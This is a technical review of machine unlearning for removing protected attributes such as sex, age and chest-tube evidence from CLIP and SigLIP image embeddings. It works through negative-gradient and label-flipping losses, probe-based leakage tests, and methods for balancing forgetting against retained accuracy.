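# Unlearning sensitive attributes with negative gradients: methods, limits and tests of removal

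## What it means to remove an attribute from a representation

Unlearning a sensitive attribute means changing a trained neural network so that its output for a picture no longer reveals a particular property of the person in it, such as sex, age, race or past medical treatment. This property is called the protected attribute. The networks discussed here are encoders that learned to match images with text and whose output many other systems reuse. They learn about sex and race from captions that mention them and photographs that show them, even though their developers did not set out to teach them either.

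One way to remove such an attribute is to reverse the direction of training on chosen examples. Ordinary training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error, and uses the slope of the loss, called the gradient, to choose each step. Negative-gradient steps increase the loss instead, which moves an image's representation away from that of the text naming its attribute. How well this removes the attribute depends on what "removal" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

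### One space for images and text

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers with a fixed length, typically 512 or 768. A text encoder does the same for a sentence. Because the two lists have the same length, the picture and the sentence are points in the same space, and we can measure how close they are.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

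cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training determines what closeness means. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known encoder pair of this kind, on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). At each step, the model received a batch of N matching pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity of those pairs and lowered that of the N² − N wrong pairings within the batch. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so there were just over a billion wrong pairings per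 step. This kind of loss is called an alignment loss. The later SigLIP models, from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), use a variant that rates each pair separately.

Once trained, the encoders can be used for tasks that nobody planned for. To search a photo collection, one encodes the query and returns the images with the highest similarity. To classify images without any labelled examples (zero-shot classification), one chooses any classes, writes a sentence for each, encodes the sentences, and assigns each image to the class with the nearest sentence. CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) used CLIP to classify people by age and sex with only four sentences, such as "a photo of a young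 woman" and "a photo of an old man".

The other common use requires no text. Researchers train a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled images, without changing the encoder. They call this classifier a probe when they use it to find out what an embedding contains. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also detect nonlinear combinations of them.

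Zero-shot classification and a linear probe can differ widely in accuracy on the same embedding. Radford and colleagues tested both with CLIP on FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled for race, gender and age. On the faces labelled White, zero-shot CLIP classified race correctly 58.3% of the time and a linear probe 93.4%. For gender, the figures were 95.9% and 96.5%. Zero-shot results depend on how the classes are worded, which may explain some of the gap for race. Either way, a poor match with the text is weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information.

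### Why someone would want an attribute removed

Privacy is one reason to remove an attribute. Hospitals have begun to share embeddings instead of scans, since embeddings take less storage and spare the recipient most of the computing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The recipients have permission to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a collapsed lung. But some of the X-rays also show a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment, and that is protected health information under both European and American law. A classifier detected the tube from the unmodified embeddings with an AUROC of 0.934. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Part of that performance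 is unavoidable because tubes are a treatment for pneumothorax, so knowing only the diagnosis would give an AUROC of 0.886.

An encoder can also pick up an attribute without captions that mention it. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier predicted sex from the embeddings of five brain-scan encoders, none of which had been trained to predict it. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5.

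A second reason is that the attribute may act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-type models and found that five recognised pneumothorax better when the X-ray showed a chest drain. Because a drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, these models did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Sex, race and age could also act as shortcuts. Simple classifiers recovered all three from the embeddings, although Sourget and colleagues caution that an attribute's presence in an embedding does not prove that a model relies on it.

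Removing age or sex usually makes disease predictions worse. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) offers two possible explanations. The model may have been using age as a shortcut, treating old-looking eyes as diseased. Or the disease may resemble ageing, as glaucoma does in its effect on the optic disc, so that removing age also removes real medical signal. Sharma tests this by comparing sick and healthy patients of the same age and, where the data allow, the same sex. In all 12 combinations of model and disease dataset, the loss of accuracy among these matched patients was too small for the test to detect reliably. This favours the shortcut explanation, though removal may still do harm in other settings.

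The unwanted attribute may also have nothing to do with the patient. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), plots showed that microscope-slide embeddings from all but one encoder clustered by scanner instead of by specimen. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that in the embeddings of BrainLM, a brain-scan encoder, batch differences such as collection site outweighed diagnosis in every dataset. A classifier built on such embeddings may rely on where the data were collected instead of on signs of disease.

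### Four goals under one name

The oldest goal is to delete the influence of particular training examples. It grew out of the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Under the strict standard described in *MUBox* (2025), the resulting model must be statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. In approximate unlearning, the two models only need to be close.

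An attribute such as sex cannot be removed by deleting training examples and retraining on the rest. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deletion works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned across many of them. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022) make the same point about images in *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*. An attribute is entangled with the rest of the picture, so deleting the pictures that show it also deletes material the model needs for its main task. The problem is worse with sex or age because every photograph of a person has some value of the attribute, so deleting them all would leave none to retrain on.

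The second, narrower goal is to break the association between an image and a text. Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026), in *SALMUBench*, built a test for this from fictitious people with invented names, phone numbers and bank details. They trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same 400 million or so ordinary pairs and gave one of them 60,000 extra pairs that linked faces to private facts. The average cosine similarity between a face and its private caption was 0.322 in that model and 0.142 in the clean one, which serves as the reference and sets the target for unlearning. Unlearning can meet this goal even if the encoder still represents the face in full detail. That is enough for a phone number, which nobody can read off a face, but the visual evidence of a person's sex remains after the link to the words "a woman" is cut.

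Hence the third goal, to make the attribute unpredictable from the embedding by any route. The formal notion is guardedness, which *LEACE* (2023) defines relative to a family of predictors. An embedding guards an attribute against that family if no member of it, given the embedding, can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. For linear predictors and the usual convex losses there is a simple equivalent. Write X for the embedding and Z for the attribute, coded 0 or 1; then X linearly guards Z exactly when

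E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0]

so that the two groups have the same average embedding. This condition leaves nonlinear predictors free. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found earlier erasure methods still vulnerable to them. Whatever a predictor can still recover is leakage.

The fourth goal, equal outcomes between groups, is about decisions, and only indirectly about embeddings. For example, a hospital might want a classifier to miss disease equally often in young and old patients. A classifier could meet this goal even if age could be predicted perfectly from the embedding.

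Progress on one of these goals need not bring progress on the others. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) applied LEACE, a method that equalises group averages, to sex, race and age in chest X-ray embeddings. Before erasure, classifiers using the radiology encoder RAD-DINO wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the reference age group. Erasure reduced the gap between the two rates from 0.136 to 0.101. A linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network's fell only from 0.998 to 0.994. An attacker trying to identify which patients had been in the classifiers' training data did as well as before (0.907 before erasure, 0.913 after). The fairness figures come from only three training runs, but the difference between the two probes is too large to attribute to noise.

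### Why failure is the wrong target

Suppose an encoder gives every photograph of a woman a similarity of +0.3 to the text "a woman", and every photograph of a man −0.3. The rule "above zero means woman" then classifies every photograph correctly. If training with a negative gradient swaps the scores, so that women score −0.3 and men +0.3, the same rule gets every photograph wrong. The scores still separate women from men perfectly, but zero-shot accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%, which would look like complete forgetting on a chart.

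The new embeddings still contain the attribute. Anyone with a few labelled photographs can train a probe on them, and it will learn that below zero means woman and get all eight right. The AUROC fell from 1 to 0, but multiplying the score by −1 restores it to 1. The score carries no information when its AUROC is 0.5 and the rule, with equal groups, is right half the time. Removal should therefore bring accuracy to chance, and accuracy far below chance is a sign that the attribute is still there with its label reversed.

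Even when the text score is at chance, the attribute may still be recoverable from the embedding. Suppose training stops when all eight photographs score exactly 0. The score measures similarity to one sentence, which is a single direction, and a 512-number embedding has 511 others at right angles to it. If women sit at +0.2 along one of those and men at −0.2, a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly. Now suppose instead that two of the women are at +0.2, two are at −0.2 and all the men are at 0. Both groups average 0, and a standard linear probe such as logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. A small neural network can respond to distance from zero, so it gets all eight right. Real encoders show a similar gap between probes without any unlearning. From the embeddings of MedCLIP, one of the six chest X-ray models, Sourget and colleagues recovered sex with an AUROC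 of 0.59 using a linear probe and 0.94 using a small neural network.

A test of unlearning must therefore check both that the attribute is gone and that everything else is still there. Guo and colleagues call these aims efficacy and fidelity, and SALMUBench scores forgetting and utility separately. Both measures are needed because an encoder that produced the same embedding for every picture would hide sex perfectly but be useless, and leaving an encoder untouched would preserve its abilities without removing anything. Sometimes both aims can't be fully met. In the Dunedin data, 88% of the X-rays with a chest tube also show a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without a tube, so any embedding from which a recipient could read the diagnosis perfectly would still reveal a good deal about the tube.

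## Reversing the sign of the alignment loss

A negative-gradient step changes a model's parameters, θ, so as to increase the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ; forget set)

Here η is the step size. Golatkar and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 under the name NegGrad, according to *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025). Melamed and colleagues proved that a single step of the right size can be enough. For a linear classifier, one step on one training example gives nearly the model that retraining without that example would have produced. For a two-layer network, they proved only that the result is close to a model satisfying the conditions that retraining leads to. Both proofs assume that the training examples are almost orthogonal, so that undoing one hardly disturbs the rest. This assumption fails for photographs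 of women, which have a great deal in common with each other and with photographs of men, and the attribute to be removed is one of the features that the photographs of women share.

Because CLIP's loss also involves mismatched pairs, a reversed step both pushes matching pairs apart and pulls mismatched pairs together.

### The contrastive loss

Take a batch of N images and their N captions. Write s_ij for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, so that s_ii belongs to a matching pair. CLIP turns the similarities of image i into probabilities:

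p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most similar caption. The loss for image i is L_i = −log p_ii, which is close to zero when the model is confident of the right caption. CLIP also has a mirror-image term, in which each caption must pick out its image, and averages the two. Differentiating the image term gives

∂L_i/∂s_ii = −(1 − p_ii)/τ

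∂L_i/∂s_ij = p_ij/τ, for j ≠ i

Sign reversal moves along these gradients instead of against them, so it pushes the matching pair apart at a rate of (1 − p_ii)/τ and pulls each mismatched pair together at a rate of p_ij/τ, in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. The pulls add up exactly to the push because the probabilities sum to 1. ("Rate" here means the slope of the loss with respect to one similarity. How far the pair actually moves also depends on the encoder and the step size.)

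This push is weakest for the best-matched pairs. Suppose a batch has 256 pairs, all 255 wrong captions are equally similar to the image, and τ is 0.01, the lowest temperature Radford and colleagues allowed in CLIP.

| Lead of the true caption in similarity | Its probability | Rate of pushing apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9999 | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.989 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.368 | 63 |
| 0 | 0.004 | 99.6 |
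| −0.05 | 0.00003 | 100 |

When the lead has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.05, the push is roughly 8,000 times as strong. It then levels off at 1/τ, however far apart the pair gets. It ends only because cosine similarity s cannot fall below −1. The gradient of s with respect to the image embedding u has length √(1 − s²)/|u|, which shrinks to zero as the two vectors come to point in opposite directions.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can offset some of the slow start. AdamW, a common choice, divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of normal size. But it does not change the balance between pairs in the same batch. Most of the update still comes from the pairs the model knows least well, and very little comes from those it has memorised best, which are probably the ones to worry about.

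The experiments of Selvas-Sala and colleagues on faces and private facts allow a rough check. They ran sign reversal on their forget set, and a simpler method that directly minimises the cosine similarity of the matching pairs, pushing every pair equally whatever its similarity. Both runs used AdamW with the same learning rate and batches of 256. After processing as many pairs as the forget set contains, sign reversal had lowered the average similarity from 0.322 to 0.313, while the direct method had lowered it to 0.262. Over the next four passes, sign reversal lowered it by 0.065 per pass, seven times as fast as at first, and ended at 0.055, overshooting the clean model's 0.142. The direct method also sped up, about threefold, so the contrastive loss probably explains only part of the acceleration.

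### Reversing the sign or flipping the label

SigLIP's sigmoid loss, which rates each pair separately, uses a learned scale t, a learned bias b and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For a pair of similarity s it is

−log σ(ts + b) if the pair matches

−log σ(−(ts + b)) if it does not

That gives two ways to separate an image from its caption. Sign reversal keeps the label "match" and increases the loss. Label flipping changes the label to "mismatch" and reduces the loss as usual. Both lower the similarity, but at different rates:

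sign reversal: t σ(−(ts + b))

label flipping: t σ(ts + b)

The two rates always add up to t, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount. The values below use t = 10 and b = −2.

| Similarity s | Sign reversal | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 9.53 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 8.81 | 1.19 |
| −0.5 | 9.99 | 0.009 |

With sign reversal, the gradient is very small while a pair is well matched and grows as the match weakens, so the updates are largest after the pair no longer matches. With label flipping, the gradient starts at nearly full strength and then fades, because the loss approaches zero once the model treats the pair as a mismatch. Label flipping seems clearly safer by this comparison, since training for too long does much less damage.

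Label flipping still stops at a somewhat arbitrary point. The values of t and b come from training on ordinary mismatched pairs, such as a portrait and a caption about a tractor. An encoder with no information about sex would still place "a photo of a woman" closer to the portrait than it places the tractor caption, because the first caption mentions a person and a photograph. Label flipping treats the two captions alike, so it can also overshoot, though less strongly.

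The closest published method to label flipping is in *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025), which deals with training images whose captions do not describe them. It freezes the image encoder and learns an additional "negative" text embedding for each caption, rather than relabelling the captions themselves. The embedding is trained with a sigmoid-style loss whose usual targets are reversed, so that the negative text mismatches the caption's own image and matches the other images. This gives the later unlearning a definite direction. Placing the negative text as far as possible from the original caption would have pushed it away from those other images too.

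### An attribute with two values

Suppose that half the captions in a batch read "a photo of a woman" and half read "a photo of a man". For an image of a woman, let q be the total probability that the model gives to all the "woman" captions. The image is pushed away from one copy of that text and pulled towards the other copies, and most of this cancels. What remains after sign reversal is

similarity to "a photo of a woman": falls at (1 − q)/τ

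similarity to "a photo of a man": rises at (1 − q)/τ

The reversed loss pulls images of women towards "a man" as hard as it pushes them away from "a woman". With τ = 0.01, the rate is 0.67 when the right text leads by 0.05 in similarity, 50 when the two texts are level, and 99.3 when the right text trails by 0.05. A model that could no longer tell the sexes apart would be at the middle point, where the rate is half its maximum and still rising. The loss doesn't make training stop there, so training continues towards swapped labels, which leave the attribute intact.

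This problem is less visible when the captions are about many different things, because the pull spreads over all the wrong captions and the image drifts towards their weighted average. When there are only two texts, the image can move only towards the other one.

Reversing the whole sigmoid loss has the same problem. The similarity between an image of a woman and "a man" rises at a rate of t σ(ts + b), slowly at first and faster as the similarity grows. But because this loss handles each pair separately, we can flip the label on "a woman" and leave "a man" marked as a mismatch. The loss then pushes the image away from both texts. It pushes harder against the text with the higher similarity, so the two similarities should get closer, although nothing forces them to become equal.

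Another solution is to drop the comparison with other captions. *CLIPErase* (2024) removes associations such as the one between pictures of apples and the word "apple". Its forgetting part reduces the similarity of the unwanted pairs and does nothing to the mismatched ones, which avoids the pull towards "a man". However, it has no natural stopping point, so it needs other terms to limit it.

### Captions that all share the attribute

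Filling the forget set with women only, to avoid the pull towards "a man", does not work with the contrastive loss. If every caption in the batch reads "a photo of a woman", then q = 1 and the net force from the image term is exactly zero, because the reversed loss pushes each image away from its own caption and towards the others, which are identical.

The mirror-image term still acts, but in an unhelpful way. It asks a single text to pick out each of m images in turn. If the text gives image i the probability r_i, sign reversal changes the similarity of that image in proportion to

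(m r_i − 1)/τ

Reversing the sign of the alignment loss raises the text similarity of images that have more than an equal share of the probability and lowers it for the rest. For example, if two images of women have similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 to the text, and τ = 0.01, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The reversed loss then pushes the first similarity up with a gradient of 76 and the second down with a gradient of the same size. The average similarity does not change, and the images spread out along the direction that the method was supposed to remove.

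Real captions vary more: "a woman in a red coat", "a woman riding a horse". Write v_j for the embedding of caption j. Under the image term, sign reversal pushes image i in the direction

−(v_i − Σ_j p_ij v_j)

which is away from its own caption and towards the weighted average of the batch. Anything that all the captions have in common drops out of the subtraction. What is left is the coat and the horse, so the loss works on unlearning those and exerts no direct force on the word "woman".

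The model's encoding of sex might still change as a side effect, because all the captions and images pass through the same parameters. In the experiment with private facts, Selvas-Sala and colleagues kept some people's facts out of the sign-reversal training. After five passes, the similarity between these people's faces and their private captions had fallen from 0.321 to 0.063, almost as far as in the forget set. The contrastive loss does not reward or penalize a general fall, since subtracting the same amount from every similarity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A developer who saw the similarity to "a woman" drop after training on a forget set of women would therefore be seeing a change that the loss does not control.

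Mixed batches restore a direct push on the attribute, along with the pull towards the opposite sex. Comparing each image with a fixed list of texts, one per class, does the same. The choice of texts matters for any forget set built from class labels. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), for example, uses the class label as the text for every image of the class and includes gradient ascent on the forget set among its baselines. With a contrastive loss, such a baseline can push directly on the class only if the comparison includes the names of other classes.

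### Which encoder to update

A similarity can fall because the image embedding moves, the text embedding moves, or both do. The loss is the same in all three cases, but the consequences for removal are very different.

Updating only the text encoder leaves the image embeddings unchanged. Text search and zero-shot classification may stop working for the attribute, but a probe trained on the image embeddings will score the same as before. If a hospital shares embeddings of X-rays, such an edit does not remove the attribute from them. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* includes two methods that also leave image embeddings unchanged. To make CLIP forget young women as a group, they erase or reweight the text embeddings that serve as the classifier, without changing either encoder.

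If only the image encoder is trained, the embedding of the text "a woman" stays fixed and the image embeddings have to move. This makes removal from the image embeddings possible but does not guarantee it. *ICED* (2026), a study of removing whole concepts from CLIP, trains only the image encoder in its gradient-ascent baseline and caps the size of the gradient for stability, which makes sense given how steeply it grows. The study also tests CLIP-LIP, which changes only the final projection of the text encoder. Both methods can be compared by their accuracy at matching images to class names, but a probe on the image embeddings could detect a change only for gradient ascent.

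Updating both encoders doesn't determine whether the image or text embeddings will change more. Every image of a woman in the batch pushes the same text embedding in much the same direction, so much of the change may occur in two text embeddings while thousands of image embeddings hardly change. It would be sensible to compare the image embeddings before and after training, as well as the similarities.

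The choice of which encoder to edit should depend on which output people will use. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) edits the text encoder to remove a concept from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes its instructions as text embeddings. The paper edits the image encoder for LLaVA, a chatbot that processes pictures through that encoder.

Some work on bias deliberately changes both image and text embeddings. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) applies similar losses to both so that they lose gender or age information together and remain aligned. *FairEnc* (2026), which concerns glaucoma detection, treats the text encoder separately. A language model rewrites each clinical note, either leaving out the patient's demographic details or replacing them with random ones, and contrastive training teaches the encoder to give the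 versions similar embeddings. The contrastive loss keeps its normal sign, with versions of the same note that differ only in demographics counted as matches.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to report the results of reversing a CLIP or SigLIP loss on captions that name sex, age, race or scanner. The analysis above follows from the formulas, and how a large encoder would behave is an open question.

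The closest evidence is again from Selvas-Sala and colleagues. They had the model rank 2,001 candidate captions for each face and averaged the reciprocal of the correct caption's rank, so a score of 1 would mean the correct caption always came first. Five passes of sign reversal lowered the score from 0.236 to 0.009, while the clean model scored 0.001. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 63.8% to 63.0%. Sign reversal can evidently break an association between image and text without badly damaging the encoder's general ability to recognise objects.

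Much of this may not carry over to sex. Every private caption contained a unique name, so an image could drift towards any of hundreds of different texts and had no single opposite. The facts were also arbitrary, whereas sex is visible in the picture.

The closest case involving sex comes from a different kind of model, the image generator. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) trained image generators on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and then tried to stop them producing male faces. They note that plain gradient ascent may also delete retained knowledge wherever the gradients of the forget and retain sets overlap, so their method adds a term that drives the two gradients towards a right angle. The CelebA models stopped generating male faces, but they relearned them faster than a model trained only on the retained data could learn them. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign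 that the information was still encoded.

### Comparing people with each other

The captions "a woman" and "a man" cause much of the trouble described so far, and a method from 2021 does without them. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, contrast examples with other examples. Their training objective is

L = α L_ce + β (L_scl − L_fcl)

L_ce is the ordinary classification loss for the main task, and α and β are weights. L_scl is a contrastive loss in which two examples match if they have the same task label. L_fcl has the same form, except that two examples match if they have the same protected attribute:

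L_fcl = −Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(h_i·h_p/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(h_i·h_k/τ) ]

Here h_i is the representation of example i, scaled to length 1, and P(i) is the set of other examples in the batch with the same attribute. The minus sign in front of L_fcl reverses that loss, so training pushes the representations of two women apart and pulls those of a woman and a man together. The other two terms keep the task classes separate.

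Pushing hard on this term can mix the two groups rather than swap them. Consider two women and two men, with one woman and one man at one point and the other pair at the opposite point. Each woman is far from the other woman and next to a man, which the reversed term strongly rewards. The two sexes also occupy the same positions, so no classifier could tell them apart. A batch of thousands will not be arranged this neatly, but mixing is still among the outcomes the loss favours. When the comparison is with two fixed texts instead, the loss favours swapping the groups.

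Shen and colleagues tested this on four datasets. They trained a small two-layer encoder on top of a frozen feature extractor, then measured leakage as the percentage of people whose attribute a linear classifier predicted correctly from the encoder's output. The figures below are averages over ten runs, given for training on the classification loss alone and for training on the full objective.

| Data and task | Attribute | Leakage, % | Task accuracy, % |
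|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, happy or sad | Race, inferred from dialect | 85.8 → 55.8 | 72.1 → 75.8 |
| Tweets, hate speech | Age | 62.7 → 52.8 | 85.0 → 83.6 |
| Biographies, 28 professions | Gender | 99.2 → 75.2 | 82.2 → 81.7 |
| Photographs, 12 activities | Gender | 72.8 → 64.4 | 59.0 → 57.1 |

The dialect result is impressive, since guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose because the training data were deliberately skewed, with 80% of the happy tweets in African American English, while the test data were balanced, so a model that ignored dialect had an advantage. Results were weaker with many classes. On the photographs, repeated linear projection, which finds the directions that predict gender and deletes them, left less leakage (60.1%) with slightly higher accuracy (57.4%).

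Shen and colleagues also trained the encoder on the two contrastive terms alone, without the classification loss, and added a classifier afterwards. Accuracy on the biographies fell to 56.6%.

These experiments provide little evidence about unlearning in CLIP. The small encoder learned the main task and learned to avoid the attribute at the same time, so it had no established knowledge to undo. The experiments also measured leakage only with linear classifiers. Shen and colleagues state that they designed the method against linear attackers and left nonlinear ones for later work.

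### Giving the push a direction

Reversing the sign of an alignment loss pushes an embedding away from a target but does little to determine where it ends up. Two recent methods try to control the destination, one for texts and one for images.

Liu and Mu (2025), in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, propose Clipout, which updates a text encoder without any images. It takes the embedding z of one prompt and makes N copies, each with a random selection of entries set to zero. In ordinary contrastive training such copies count as matches. Clipout treats them as mismatches and minimises

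(1/N) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) − 1/τ

where z_i is the i-th masked copy and sim is their similarity. The result is closer to label flipping than to sign reversal. Training reduces the loss, and the push between two copies fades as they separate, because each copy's similarity to itself stays at 1 and takes up more and more of the probability. Liu and Mu describe the copies as tending towards opposite directions. With cosine similarity that cannot happen, since both copies come from the same vector and every term in their product is either zero or a square. The furthest apart they can get is a right angle. This gives Clipout a built-in limit that reversed image-text losses lack.

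In one test, Liu and Mu trained Stable Diffusion to draw a particular person from a dataset of faces, using the personalisation technique DreamBooth, and then removed that person with Clipout. A face detector found no face in 94% of the images generated for the person's prompt, up from 6% before removal. The best of four competing methods reached 76%. For the prompt "a photo of female person", the share of images with no detected face rose only from 0 to 3%. Sex was thus an attribute the method was supposed to keep, and the experiment does not show that Clipout could remove it. Clipout also cannot remove anything from image embeddings, because it does not change an image encoder.

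DIET, by Kunananthaseelan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DIET*, updates only the image encoder. It is for developers who have no retain set, only the names of the classes they want to keep. The method maps each image embedding into a ball with a curved geometry in which the distance to the boundary is infinite. It places the texts of the retained classes on the boundary and moves each unwanted image towards one of them. Because an infinite distance is useless as a loss, DIET minimises a finite substitute, the Busemann function. For an image at z and a text at the boundary point p, this is

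δ_p(z) = log( |p − z|² / (1 − |z|²) )

which falls as z approaches p. An assignment procedure called optimal transport decides which wrong class each image should move towards, and a further penalty keeps the image away from the other retained classes.

Kunananthaseelan and colleagues tested DIET on flowers, pets, cars and food, removing five classes in turn from each dataset with 16 images per class. On average, accuracy on the removed class fell from 79.1% to 8.1%, and accuracy on the test set fell from 77.8% to 69.0%. Gradient ascent without a retain set made the model forget the class completely but left test accuracy at 31.7%. With a version of gradient ascent that used retain images and changed the encoder's own weights instead of a small added module, accuracy on the removed class was still 73.2%. The two versions differ in more than the retain images, so comparing them does not isolate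 the effect of those images. The results are consistent with a loss that barely acts at first and is hard to stop later.

The choice of destination also affected removal. When random points on the boundary replaced class names as destinations, accuracy on removed pet breeds rose from 3.5% to 17.8%, and on removed flowers from 6.1% to 27.7%. Kunananthaseelan and colleagues acknowledge that DIET weakens but does not eliminate the alignment between image and text, and that it may not suit cases where the law requires complete removal.

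DIET moves images of a Shiba Inu towards the names of other breeds, of which there are dozens. If the class to remove were "woman" and the only other class were "man", DIET would move every image of a woman towards "man", and the encoder would learn to classify women as men. Removing a binary attribute requires a target that both groups can share, such as a point equally close to the two texts. Neither a reversed loss nor a wrong label provides such a target.

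## Keeping other abilities intact during unlearning

Gradient ascent on a forget set does nothing to protect the encoder's other abilities. *CLIPErase* reports one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, in which gradient ascent lowered CLIP's accuracy from 86.1% to 4.4% on the unwanted class and from 72.9% to 5.2% on the remaining classes. Most methods therefore add a second loss, computed on a retain set.

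### One loss to forget, one to retain

The usual joint objective is

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + λ L_forget(θ)

L_retain is usually the alignment loss on the retain set. L_forget is any loss that falls as the model forgets, such as the negative of the alignment loss (sign reversal) or the average cosine similarity of the unwanted pairs. The weight λ on L_forget sets the trade-off between them. Once training settles, a small change that lowers L_forget further would raise L_retain by λ times as much, so a larger λ produces more forgetting but also more damage. Some methods also put a weight on L_retain, but in plain gradient descent doubling both weights only doubles the step size, so only their ratio affects the direction.

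The balance between the forget and retain terms changes during training even if λ is constant. The gradient of a reversed contrastive loss grows as pairs separate, so a forget term that is negligible at first can dominate later. The retain gradient also starts small, because the original model already does well on the retain loss, and it grows only when unlearning worsens that performance.

### Why the gradients conflict

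Write g_r and g_f for the gradients of L_retain and L_forget. A step of size η against g_f changes the retain loss by about −η (g_f · g_r), so forgetting does damage when the dot product is negative. (Papers that define g_f from the ordinary loss on the forget set, before reversing its sign, have a conflict when the dot product is positive.)

The two gradients interact through shared features. In a model that scores an image with features x as w · x, the gradient of the loss on that image is a multiple of x. The dot product of two images' gradients is therefore proportional to the dot product of their features, and a gradient step on one image doesn't change the score of another that shares no features with it. Chest tubes and pneumothorax usually appear in the same X-ray, so a step that changes the response to one is likely to change the response to the other.

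*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this dot product also determines the minimum retained performance a model must lose for a given amount of forgetting, and that this loss grows as the conflict gets stronger. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the update of a weight matrix into separate directions and proves that along any direction where the conflict is strong enough, a small step that improves one objective makes the other worse.

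Mandal and Gottwald saw side effects of this kind when they removed male faces from an image generator. The faces it produced afterwards had broader smiles, and the women wore more eye make-up. Perhaps the women in the training photographs smiled and wore make-up more often than the men, so pushing the generator away from "male" changed those features too.

Two parameters are enough to show what the weight can and cannot do. Let g_r = (1, 0) and g_f = (−1, 2), whose dot product is −1. A step against g_f alone lowers the forget loss by 5η and raises the retain loss by η. The joint gradient is (1 − λ, 2λ), with these effects for a small step:

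| λ | Joint gradient | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.9η | +0.5η |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | −0.5η | −1.5η |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | −4η |
| 2 | (−1, 4) | +η | −9η |

Both losses fall only if λ is between 0.2 and 1. That range depends on the gradients, which change at every step, so a value of λ that works early in training may fail later.

### Projecting out the conflict

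Instead of tuning λ, one can remove the part of g_f that does the damage:

g_f − (g_f · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r, if g_f · g_r < 0

In the example this is (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). The result is at right angles to g_r, so the step leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order, which is a good approximation when the step is short. The projected step equals the joint gradient at λ = 1 only because of the numbers chosen here. The forget loss now falls by 4η instead of 5η. In general, projection keeps a fraction 1 − cos²φ of this decrease, where φ is the angle between the gradients. If the gradients point in opposite directions, this fraction is zero.

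*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed this kind of projection for networks that learn several tasks at once. *PURGE* (2026) applies it to unlearning, using a formula from continual learning, where a network learns new tasks without losing old ones. According to *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026), among steps of the same length that leave the retain loss unchanged to first order, the projected step produces the fastest forgetting.

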